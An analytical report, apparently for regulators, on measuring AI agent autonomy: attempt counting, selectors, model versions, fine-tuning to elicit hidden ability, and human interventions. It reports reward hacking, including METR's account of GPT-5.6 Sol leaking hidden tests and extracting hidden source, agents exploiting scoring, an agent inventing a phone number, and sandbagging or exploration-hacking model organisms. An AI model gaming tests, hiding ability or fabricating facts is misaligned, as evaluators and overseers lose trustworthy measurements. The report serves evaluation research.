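This ceiling is low when successes are rare. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. But if the user relies on a selector that is right 95 percent of the time to choose which attempt to submit, the user submits a success only about 16 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes the selector's mistakes are independent. Real selectors may approve the same kind of wrong answer every time, so repeating the judgment does not help much.

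### How well selection works in practice

Brown and colleagues measured this levelling-off in 2024. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, attempt each of 128 math problems 10,000 times. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000. They then picked answers by majority vote, by the ratings of a learned scorer, and by a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems answered correctly.

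Extra attempts helped much more when tests showed which ones had succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. But the working repairs were identified with the benchmark's own tests, and a user with a new fault may have no such tests.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by about half on average, but every selection method lagged behind and some got worse. This happened even though agents should be easier to judge than short answers, because an agent's record includes error messages and the output of its commands. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting the models judge themselves. That comparison may overstate how well the models judge themselves, because the self-judgment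 score covers only attempts that had really succeeded, so a model that approved everything would score well.

Suvarna and colleagues found the opposite when judges had to pick one attempt from the same 32. On TBLite, a set of command-line tasks easier than those in Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B picked a success from its own attempts 54.2 percent of the time, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 did so 64.6 percent of the time.

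*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved selection by changing how the judge gives its rating. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5 often gives two attempts the same rating. The new method averages all the ratings the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, and runs a tournament between the attempts. In one example, two attempts both sped up a slow database query, but only one had checked that the new query returned the same data. The ordinary judge rated them equal in 88 of 100 trials, while the new method, with a 20-point scale, preferred the correct attempt in 77. Across many pairs of attempts, the new method was right about 77 percent of the time. Repeating the judgment 16 times raised accuracy by less than 3 points, because averaging removes random variation but not a bias that the judgments share.

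The table compares these selectors with a random pick and a perfect verifier. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that each selector achieved.

| Study and benchmark | Attempts per task | Random pick | Best selector | Perfect verifier | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
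| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3, from different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, TBLite | 32 | 42.0% | 64.6% | 85.0% | 53% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | 21.6% | 44.0% | 56.2% | 65% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B would cross a 50 percent threshold under a pass@32 rule. It would stay below that threshold if one attempt had to be chosen for use, even if GLM-5.2 made the choice.

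A selector can do better if it inspects the finished work instead of only reading the record. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that derives a list of requirements from the task, runs checks on the files the agent left behind, and keeps the evidence. With five attempts per task, it picked a successful attempt on 80 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, compared with 74 for Kwok's method using the same judging model. A perfect verifier would have reached 86. The 80 is slightly inflated because a task counted if any attempt tied for first place had succeeded.

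On six tasks, at least one attempt succeeded but the selector did not choose a successful one. On two of these, it approved a failed attempt after relying on material the agent had produced. On two more, it read a clause of the task too literally and rejected the only success. On the last two, it could not run the necessary checks, in one case because the sandbox lacked the required image-analysis model.

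Sun and colleagues also let an agent consult the verifier while it worked. The agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. A verifier is therefore part of the test configuration. A definition should specify whether the model may use one and should count the verifier's computation towards the inference budget.

### When a failed attempt cannot be taken back

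Even a perfect verifier is useful only if the model can try again. Benchmarks restore the starting conditions after each attempt, which is often impossible outside a test. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own record, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. For example, deleting the record of a payment does not return the money. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early mistake that can't be undone can also limit later corrections.

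An undo command does not make an action safe to repeat. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a sound claim that an action is reversible requires a record of the earlier state, authority to restore it, a tested way to do so and protection for any work done since. The claim must also rule out outside effects that nobody can reverse. Overwriting a shared document may meet these conditions, but emailing it to the wrong customer does not. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a mechanism for reversing an agent's actions or stored information in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects were rarer still.

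Detection can also end a series of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting someone who blocks all further attempts. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of detection after each failure, the chance of eventual success is 71 percent. It falls to 33 percent if half of all failures are detected. If every failure is detected, the chance is 20 percent, the same as for a single attempt. A pass@20 score of 99 percent would greatly overstate the chance of success in all three cases.

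Failures may also cost too much to justify further attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of success needs five attempts on average, four of which fail. If each attempt costs $10 and a success is worth $1,000, the user breaks even when each failure causes about $237 of damage. If failures cause more damage than that, even the first attempt loses money on average.

Users can sometimes avoid these problems by rehearsing. A company can try twenty repairs on copies of its software, test them all and install one that works. It can't rehearse a negotiation with a real supplier, because the supplier remembers the first offer.

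### A rule for each type of task

The right way to count attempts therefore depends on whether the person using the model can recognise a success, and on whether a failure causes little damage and leaves the next attempt possible.

| | Failures are cheap | Failures are costly or end the series |
|---|---|---|
| **Success is obvious** | pass@k, with *k* set by the budget. Example: a proof that Lean can check | Single-attempt success, or the chance of success before detection. Example: breaking into a closely watched network |
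| **Success is hard to recognise** | Success rate of the attempt that a stated selector picks. Example: a market analysis | Single-attempt success, or success every time if the system must work repeatedly. Example: paying suppliers |

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction for hacking tasks. It uses pass@1 where the target keeps the effects of earlier actions and the attacker has only one chance, and pass@k where the attacker can start afresh. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that in ordinary programming an engineer runs an agent once and needs that run to succeed. Many users do work this way, but an engineer with good tests can cheaply run the agent five times.

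A law against misuse should use pass@k when an attacker has many possible targets, because the attacker needs only one success and can move on when one company shuts them out. A failed attempt can harm the victim badly but set the attacker back very little, and the law should judge failures by their consequences for the attacker. Attacks on many similar networks therefore belong under pass@k even if each network allows only one attempt.

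Pass@k may even be too lenient, because it assumes every attempt starts from scratch. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that, in its tests, improving the prompt between attempts worked better than simply repeating them. A tester measuring this threat should allow the same kind of improvement between attempts.

But the objection does not hold for every malicious task. An attacker who needs one particular target may get only one attempt. Someone who gets twenty versions of technical instructions from a model, only one of them correct, still has to find out which one. An expert may recognize it at once, while a novice may have to try them one by one, which takes time and materials and risks discovery. For such tasks, the regulator should state what the misuser is able to check, then score the attempt that person would choose.

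### What counts as a success

These rules also assume that the examiner can recognise a success. Jiang and colleagues ran one agent on five software repairs. It passed 80 percent of the hidden tests on average but fully repaired only one of the five programs. They also warn against treating each test as a separate attempt. If a single attempt passes four of ten tests, putting those numbers into the pass@k formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6 percent for a program that does not work. A definition should count an attempt as successful only if it meets all the task's requirements.

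An attempt can pass every test and still break a stated requirement. One Terminal-Bench task requires a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and states an equation that the two must satisfy. Sun and colleagues' verifier ran one agent's program on 4,083 matrices and found one for which the equation failed. The benchmark had given the program full marks because it checked correctness on only one matrix of each size. Its speed test used a hundred more per size but did not check the answers.

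Models also exploit the test itself. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

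The estimate of Sol's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Against a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

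If a law covered models that can do a full working week of skilled work, Sol would be exempt only under the standard method. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes the highest figure hard to accept. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

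Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a commercial ranking, since customers do not want faked work. For an autonomy threshold, it can wrongly place a model below the threshold, because a model that cheats whenever it can scores low even if it could have done the work honestly. The developer would then have little reason to train the model to stop cheating before the official test.

A tester can calculate the score twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the cheating does not affect the verdict. If they don't, as with Sol and the 40-hour line, the tester should close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may reduce the number of repeats. If the model keeps finding new loopholes, the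 tester should leave the verdict open, since a low score would then be weak evidence of what the model can do.

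## Which version of the model is tested, and whether it may be trained further

A developer usually produces several versions of a model with different weights, and anyone who has the weights can produce more. The choice of version can decide whether a law covers the model. As released, Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, succeeded in 33 percent of its attempts at the Thinkingbox business tasks. After Li and colleagues trained it on 168 other tasks of the same kind, it succeeded in 53 percent. A law with a 50 percent threshold would exempt the model unless the trained version counted.

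### Four versions of one model

Developers train a model in stages, and a tester could use the version that comes out of any of them:

- The base model has learned only to predict text. Given a task, it may continue the text with further instructions instead of doing the work.
- The release version has had more training to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The company often adds filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers.
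- A reduced-refusal version follows instructions but has little or no training to refuse, and the tester runs it without filters.
- An agent version has had extra training on long tasks with tools, from the developer or from a user.

A base model's low score on a task is weak evidence that it can't do the task, as METR's experiments with GPT-4 showed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that their small base models often did not meaningfully attempt a task until they were trained on better answers.

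Refusals lower a score in the same way as failures. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking exercises, refuses 40 and completes 36 of the other 60. Its score is 36 percent if refusals count as failures. It is 60 percent if the tester leaves them out, which assumes that the refused exercises were no harder than the rest. If the model could do none of the exercises it refused, the right figure is 36 percent, and if it could do all of them, 76 percent. Neither score therefore establishes whether it can do half of the exercises.

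Some refusals are also hard to spot because the model gives a vague answer or stops early without stating that it is refusing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by UK AISI, that training against explicit refusals may leave hidden underperformance in place. Reading the records helps, but testing a version without refusal training gives better evidence, and the Code of Practice already says that testers should have access to the least-safeguarded versions.

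Training that removes refusals can itself make a model less capable. When Taylor and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most of the ability tests fell too. A tester should therefore run both the release version and the reduced-refusal version, and count whichever scores higher overall. The reduced-refusal version also needs a more secure test environment, since it may no longer refuse harmful actions. UK AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards in the July 2026 exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

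### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Testers can train a model further in two main ways. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, they collect records of a person or a stronger model doing the task well, then adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token in those records. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it works only if some attempts succeed.

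A higher score after training can mean either that the model already had the ability or that the training supplied it. Greenblatt and colleagues draw a related distinction for prompts, in which a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. Their definition leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, although they note that users who can fine-tune a model could exploit those too.

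Scores before and after training can't separate the two cases, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out. A hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score at the start, and training can improve both. They propose measuring how much information the training puts into the weights. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example *i*, using the model's prediction just before it trains on that example. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. If *L* is the finished model's average cost on new examples, the excess description length over *n* examples is

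EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*).

Suppose two hypothetical models each train on 100 examples and end up needing 1 bit per example. The first needs 10 bits for each of the first two examples and 1 bit for every later one, so its EDL is 18 bits. The second improves evenly from 10 bits to 1, so its EDL is about 450 bits. The trained models are equally good, but the first model's rapid improvement suggests that it already had the ability before training.

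This matters to a regulator because, as Donoway and colleagues argue, people with few resources may bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more information and is more predictable. So far, they have supported this only with proofs and toy models. A sudden early improvement can also come from learning the answer format, and one well-chosen example can sometimes teach a general rule. The measure is not ready for use in a law on agents that work for hours.

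### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid a known amount of ability in password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters, which imitated a much weaker model unless given the password. They tried to recover the hidden ability by training the models further without the password, and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when given the password.

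On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

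Recovery was incomplete in several cases:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the trained model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below the password score, however many demonstrations it got. A tester will face this problem if a model's ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate the task.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance in programming, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely reached a correct solution.
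- In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data as models that acquired it later.

According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also recovered hidden abilities with a few demonstrations, and with training against refusals. Taylor and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and had one team hide abilities and another test for them. The first team made five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The testing team did not know which models were locked.

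Prompting failed on Cedar, which improved less with new prompts than some models with no hidden performance. Training recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance. For each task, the testers trained the model repeatedly on one record of a Claude model succeeding and kept the version that scored highest. The team had only 80 person-hours and ran out of time to set up training for tasks with tools, but when the researchers ran that test on Oak after the exercise, it also recovered all of the hidden performance. A law that relies on fine-tuning would have to allow enough time to set it up for agent tasks, since an autonomy threshold depends on them.

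The single demonstration also recovered more than the researchers had hidden. Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking exercises with its password, but about 35 points higher after training. Some of the extra gain may be ability that even the unlocked model did not show, and some may be new ability. Keeping the best-scoring stage also inflates the result, for the same reason that keeping the best of ten scaffolds does. Models with nothing hidden also gained, by 10 points in two cases.

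In tic-tac-toe, the computer opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. After training on one game, most of the models won almost every time, but their scores were no evidence of how well they could play against other opponents.

Training on different tasks avoids this problem but can miss a narrowly hidden ability. Training Cedar on one demonstration of a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points in tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on other tasks barely improved its score on the hacking exercises. Training against refusals recovered nothing from either model. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this method worked in earlier studies partly because the training data were much closer to the tests.

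With a real model, a tester has no password score to aim for. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation. When the score stops rising, the tester cannot tell from that alone whether nothing is left to recover or the method has failed.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test model that resists prompting and partly resists further training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that resist reinforcement learning by deliberately underperforming. Researchers built these models to behave this way, so they are not evidence that released models do. But they show that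 a low score after a failed training run does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

### Training on tasks like the test

The Thinkingbox experiment is closer to what a user with a commercial purpose would do. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models by reinforcement learning, with the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result as the reward. They trained all the weights of the strongest model. For the other two they used LoRA, which needs less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

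| Model | Method | Training tasks | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@20 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | All weights | 187 | 51.70% | 60.78% | 89.35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LoRA | 168 | 32.94% | 53.17% | 78.50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 157 | 5.65% | 13.33% | 29.19% |

After training, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 58.31 percent. The standard errors are 1.7 points for the Qwen model and 2.0 for Astra, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is still remarkable that a model with 27 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's flagship after training on fewer than 200 tasks. With a legal threshold of 55 percent, Astra would be covered, and the Qwen model would be exempt before the training but covered after it.

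The training tasks were separate from the 507 test tasks but used the same tools, simulated users and scoring. Li and colleagues do not report excluding any type of company or set of company rules from the training, and they do not explain how they chose the best version from each run. If they chose it by its score on the test tasks, the results are somewhat too high. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with this environment, which would not help an agent in a real insurance office.

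The scores before training suggest that reinforcement mostly made the models succeed more often at tasks they could already complete. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, far more than its average after training. The same was true of the other two models. Qwen3.5-9B gained 22 points on retail tasks, where it had succeeded in a fifth of its attempts, but only about 1 point each on banking and consulting tasks, where it had almost always failed. Li and colleagues had also selected training tasks that the model could complete some of the time, since a task it always fails gives it nothing to reinforce. But these averages don't rule out that a model learned something new. Testing that would require checking whether the trained models complete tasks that the untrained ones never did.

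### What a rule could cap

There is a good case for allowing training in the test. A user who has the weights can fine-tune them, and the password experiments show that one example may be enough to bring out an ability that prompting does not. If the law forbade training in the test, a developer could hide an ability beforehand and leave its customers to restore it by fine-tuning.

The argument against allowing further training is that, with enough of it, the test measures the training data. Someone with thousands of good records of network attacks could probably train many general models to carry out such attacks. A law that counted the results would restrict all of those models because of a data set their developers never had. The regulator would also have no way to tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one. A limit on training is therefore necessary, and it could apply to any of several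 quantities.

*The number of examples* is easy to check, but a low number does not guarantee that the training only reveals an ability. In tic-tac-toe, training on a single example did more than that. In reinforcement learning, the number of examples also doesn't measure the amount of training, because the model attempts each task repeatedly. Li and colleagues scheduled 144 attempts per training step and chose the version of Qwen3.8-27B from step 50, after about 7,200 attempts at 187 tasks. A law should therefore cap attempts as well as tasks for reinforcement learning.

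If the limit on further training is set as a share of the compute used in original training, even 1 percent could allow a great deal of teaching. Davidson and co-authors found that fine-tuning usually stays under that level. For a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, 1 percent is 10^24, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A percentage limit also allows more training for larger models, although a user's budget does not grow with the model. A fixed amount of compute, based on what the relevant user could afford, makes more sense.

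The training's *closeness to the test tasks* matters most for interpreting the score. Training on the test tasks should never count, but training only on unrelated tasks would have missed what Oak was hiding. A reasonable compromise is to train on the same kind of work in a different environment, for example on network attacks against machines and software that do not appear in the test. The tester should also choose the final version by its score on tasks used in neither the training nor the test.

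Who trains the model also matters, because a developer that wants an exemption has little reason to train it well, just as it has little reason to look for a better scaffold. An independent tester would need at least the second of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. The developer can provide that level through a service, without handing over the weights.

A tester can also give the same training to a comparison model, as Taylor and colleagues did with a weaker model that they knew was not underperforming. Suppose the invented model from the first section rises from 38 to 55 percent on the software repairs after 16 demonstrations. If the comparison model rises from 20 to 37 percent, the demonstrations probably taught both models something or fixed a fault they shared, such as a wrong answer format. If the comparison model rises only to 22 percent, the first model more likely already had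 an ability that the ordinary test missed.

### Published weights and weights the developer keeps

The right amount of training depends on who can change the model after release.

| What users get | Version to test | Training to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Reduced-refusal version, and the base model if the company publishes it | Both methods, up to what the relevant user could afford |
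| Access with a fine-tuning service | The version that customers can train, plus the reduced-refusal version | What the service permits, with its limits on data and amount |
| Access without fine-tuning | Release version and reduced-refusal version | A short run on a few demonstrations, to check for hidden ability |

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't prevent anyone from removing refusals or training the model as an agent, and filters outside the weights no longer protect anything. Tests of such models should therefore allow substantial further training.

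If the developer doesn't release the weights or sell fine-tuning, customers can't train the model. A high score after 7,200 training attempts then describes a system that no customer can build, and counting that score would wrongly bring the model under a law against misuse by customers. A short training run is still worthwhile. If training on one demonstration from a different environment raises the score from 30 to 60 percent, the first score was probably a poor measure, and the tester should look for a prompt or scaffold that gets the same result without training.

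The developer's own versions still matter when it keeps the weights private. Its staff can train the model as far as they like, so a law concerned with agents working inside the company should cover the most capable version in internal use. Someone may also steal the weights and could then do anything that a user of published weights can. The regulator could require the fuller test when the developer's security is too weak to stop likely attackers. The fuller test should also come before any decision to publish the weights or open a fine-tuning service, because either step lets users train the model further.

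## What counts as unassisted: hints, restarts and other interventions

A person can help a model during an attempt, so a definition of autonomy has to specify which kinds of help the model can receive and still count as working alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully for the company's researchers involved at least one intervention. Counting all of these tasks therefore gives more than twice as many successes as counting only those without an intervention.

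An intervention is any human action during an attempt that changes the information available to the model, what it does or which failures it can recover from. Some interventions supply an ability that the model lacks, while others only restore the test conditions.

### What each kind of help supplies

| Help | When it only restores or completes the test | When it supplies an ability |
|---|---|---|
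| Task statement | It gives the goal, the limits and the facts a contractor would get | It breaks the work into steps, so the model need not plan |
| Answer to a question | It gives a fact only the user knows, such as which address is current | It explains how to do part of the work |
| Hint | Never | It suggests what to try next |
| Correction | The tester's own instructions were wrong | It finds the model's mistake, and perhaps fixes it |
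| Approval | The person agrees to every request | The person refuses bad requests |
| Repair of equipment | The fault would have stopped a person too | The model caused the fault, or had the means to fix it |
| Restart | The run resumes where a crash ended it | A person notices that the run is failing and begins again |
| Choosing the best run | Never | A person recognises which run succeeded |

In most cases, a run still counts as unassisted if a competent person with the same tools would also have needed the help, and the tester could have written it down before seeing the model's work. For example, anyone would need to know which address is current, and the tester can put it in a file beforehand. A hint usually responds to a mistake the model has just made, so the tester can't prepare it in the same way.

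The task statement comes before the attempt, so it is not an intervention, but it can supply much of the help a model needs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding product. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew the field better. A law should therefore fix the wording of each task, preferably before any model has tried it.

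Restarts and reminders are harder to classify because a program can often give them. Rodionov's scaffold restarted the agent after a crash and reminded it of the goal when it stopped early. If a person types the same reminder, it is an intervention. A program sends it under a fixed condition, whereas a person may send it after noticing that the work is poor. If a fixed message would do, the tester should put it in the scaffold and run the test again. (An earlier section covers software that chooses among runs.)

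### One log under several rules

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's order records into new software and produce reports that match the old ones. A skilled person would need ten hours, and the agent happens to take ten hours too. Its reports pass every check. The log of this invented attempt lists six interventions:

| Time | What the person did | Minutes | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Answered the agent's question about which of two customer lists was current | 1 | 1 |
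| 2:10 | Approved a request to overwrite a test copy, as with every such request | 1 | 0 |
| 3:30 | Replaced a failed disk and resumed the run | 20 | 0 |
| 5:15 | Told the agent that the date format was making its imports fail | 2 | 3 |
| 7:00 | Pointed out the one wrong figure among 64 in a report | 5 | 6 |
| 8:20 | Told the agent to continue when it stopped too early | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how much information each message supplied, in bits. A message that picks out one of *n* equally likely possibilities supplies log₂ *n* bits, so identifying which of 64 figures is wrong supplies 6 bits. The hint about dates supplies 3 bits if there were eight plausible causes. The log totals 30 minutes and 11 bits.

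| Rule | Result for this attempt | Unassisted? |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention of any kind | 6 interventions | No |
| No intervention that supplies an ability | 3: the hint, the correction and the instruction to continue | No |
| At most five interventions | 6 | No |
| At most five, leaving out repairs of equipment | 5 | Yes |
| Human time up to 5 percent of the ten hours | 30 minutes, with 30 allowed | Yes |
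| Human time up to 2 percent | 30 minutes, with 12 allowed | No |
| Human time up to 2 percent, leaving out repairs | 10 minutes, with 12 allowed | Yes |
| At most 16 bits | 11 bits | Yes |

A rule that allows *no interventions* leaves little to argue about, but an agent would fail the test if someone had to replace a broken disk. *A maximum number of interventions per task* solves this problem only if repairs don't count toward the maximum, and a supervisor can get around it by putting four hints into one message. The same maximum is also stricter on long tasks, because they give people more occasions to step in.

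*Human minutes* suit a law about jobs, since an employer cares that half an hour of supervision replaced ten hours of work. They understate expert help, because a hint that takes two minutes to type may draw on years of experience. *Bits* can also misstate how much an intervention helped, since the 3-bit hint may have saved the whole task while the 6-bit correction changed one figure. In real work, people would also disagree about how many possibilities there were.

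*Success as a function of help* requires more attempts. Suppose the tester runs the task ten times at each level of help. With only answers, approvals and repairs, the agent succeeds twice. If the tester also tells it to continue whenever it stops early, it succeeds four times. Adding the hint about dates raises this to seven, and adding a person's corrections raises it to nine. With a 50 percent threshold, the agent passes only at the two levels that include the hint.

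A tester can use fewer resources by copying the run just before each intervention and letting the copy continue without help. If the copy solves the date problem an hour later, the hint saved time but did not supply a missing ability. This works in a sandbox, but a tester can't copy a conversation with a real supplier.

### Help that testers fix in advance

A simulated user, like the ones in the Thinkingbox business tasks, can provide private facts without volunteering hints if it answers only when asked. The test then also measures whether the agent notices that a fact is missing. But if the simulated user departs from its instructions, it may help one model more than another.

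Cybench, a 2024 set of 40 hacking exercises, could be run unguided, with the agent given only the final goal, or guided, with a series of smaller questions leading to it. The models of the time solved about 3 percentage points more of the exercises with guidance. The questions gave the agent part of the plan, so a guided success was not unassisted. But because every model got the same questions, testers could measure how much the questions helped, which is much harder when a supervisor improvises.

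### Interventions in longer tests

Agents tested in the outside world meet obstacles that nobody planned for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend that people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test and record when, why and how they helped. In their own test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with five interventions.

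Apple's rules and faulty infrastructure accounted for four of the five interventions. Apple stops software from clicking through sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication, a person had to approve the release, and the scaffold crashed once. In the fifth, the agent could not find login details it had received earlier, and recovered after a team member prompted it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor memory management, not a gap in capability. For an autonomy threshold, this intervention should count against the agent, because keeping track of login details over a ten-day run is part of working alone.

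They also acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. Whether the help with Apple's dialogs should count is debatable too, and depends on what the law is for. Someone who wants to flood the App Store with spam can easily click the button for the agent, but a system with no human accomplice would be stuck at that point, however well it could do the rest.

A rule against help can also make an agent behave worse. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the testers. The testers had said they would judge it on avoidable human input, and they suspect this encouraged it to make one up. A definition should therefore let an agent ask for facts that only the user knows, and count invented facts as errors in its work.

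Other studies of this kind give less detail about human help. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten and found that in five, people only set up the test, in two they monitored it, and in two they collaborated with the agent. The tenth, by Papailiopoulos and co-workers, compared agents working alone with agents guided by people. They asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that exploited the scoring. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network handled multi-step calculations that were not in the network's training data. This is a single experiment, but a report that mentioned only the success would have greatly overstated the agent's autonomy.

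Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with $3,000 for model use per question. They report three interventions during the runs:

- They changed the scaffold to work around a bug that crashed sessions.
- They extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject".
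- They asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the prose was too hard to follow.

Kirgis and colleagues also supplied credentials and set up the code repository, which they class as logistical help. The bug fix restored the test, and the extension increased the time budget. The request for a rewrite was a correction, because a person had noticed a fault the agents had left in. After the fix, the scaffold automatically reset the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Each reset lost some of the agent's accumulated context, though the researchers doubt this changed the outcome.

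The original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The help strengthens the evidence that the agents fell short, since agents that fail with an extra day and an editor's advice would probably have failed without them. If the papers had passed, the same help would have made it doubtful that the agents had done the research alone. A tester can therefore allow generous help when trying to show that a model falls below a threshold, but has to limit it strictly when trying to show that the model exceeds one.

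Kirgis and colleagues also mention a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small language models. According to the note, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out. When Kirgis and colleagues did their own follow-up run with GPT-5.6 Sol, a program resumed the work automatically. The two methods have much the same effect, but only the first would break a rule against human intervention.

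### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as an AI system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. A system could therefore fit this definition even if people intervened often, but it might then not meet an autonomy threshold.

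The figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks covers six months of work. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. "One or more" interventions could mean a single reply or ten corrections. Researchers may also step in when an agent would have recovered by itself, so the figure doesn't show how many assisted tasks would have failed without help.

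Suppose agents succeed at 70 of 100 such tasks, and 40 of the 70 successes involved an intervention. If help never made things worse, the agents would have completed between 30 and 70 of the tasks alone. That range includes 50, so we can't tell from the record whether they would cross a 50 percent threshold. A company could narrow the range by choosing some tasks at random and leaving the agents to work on them without help.

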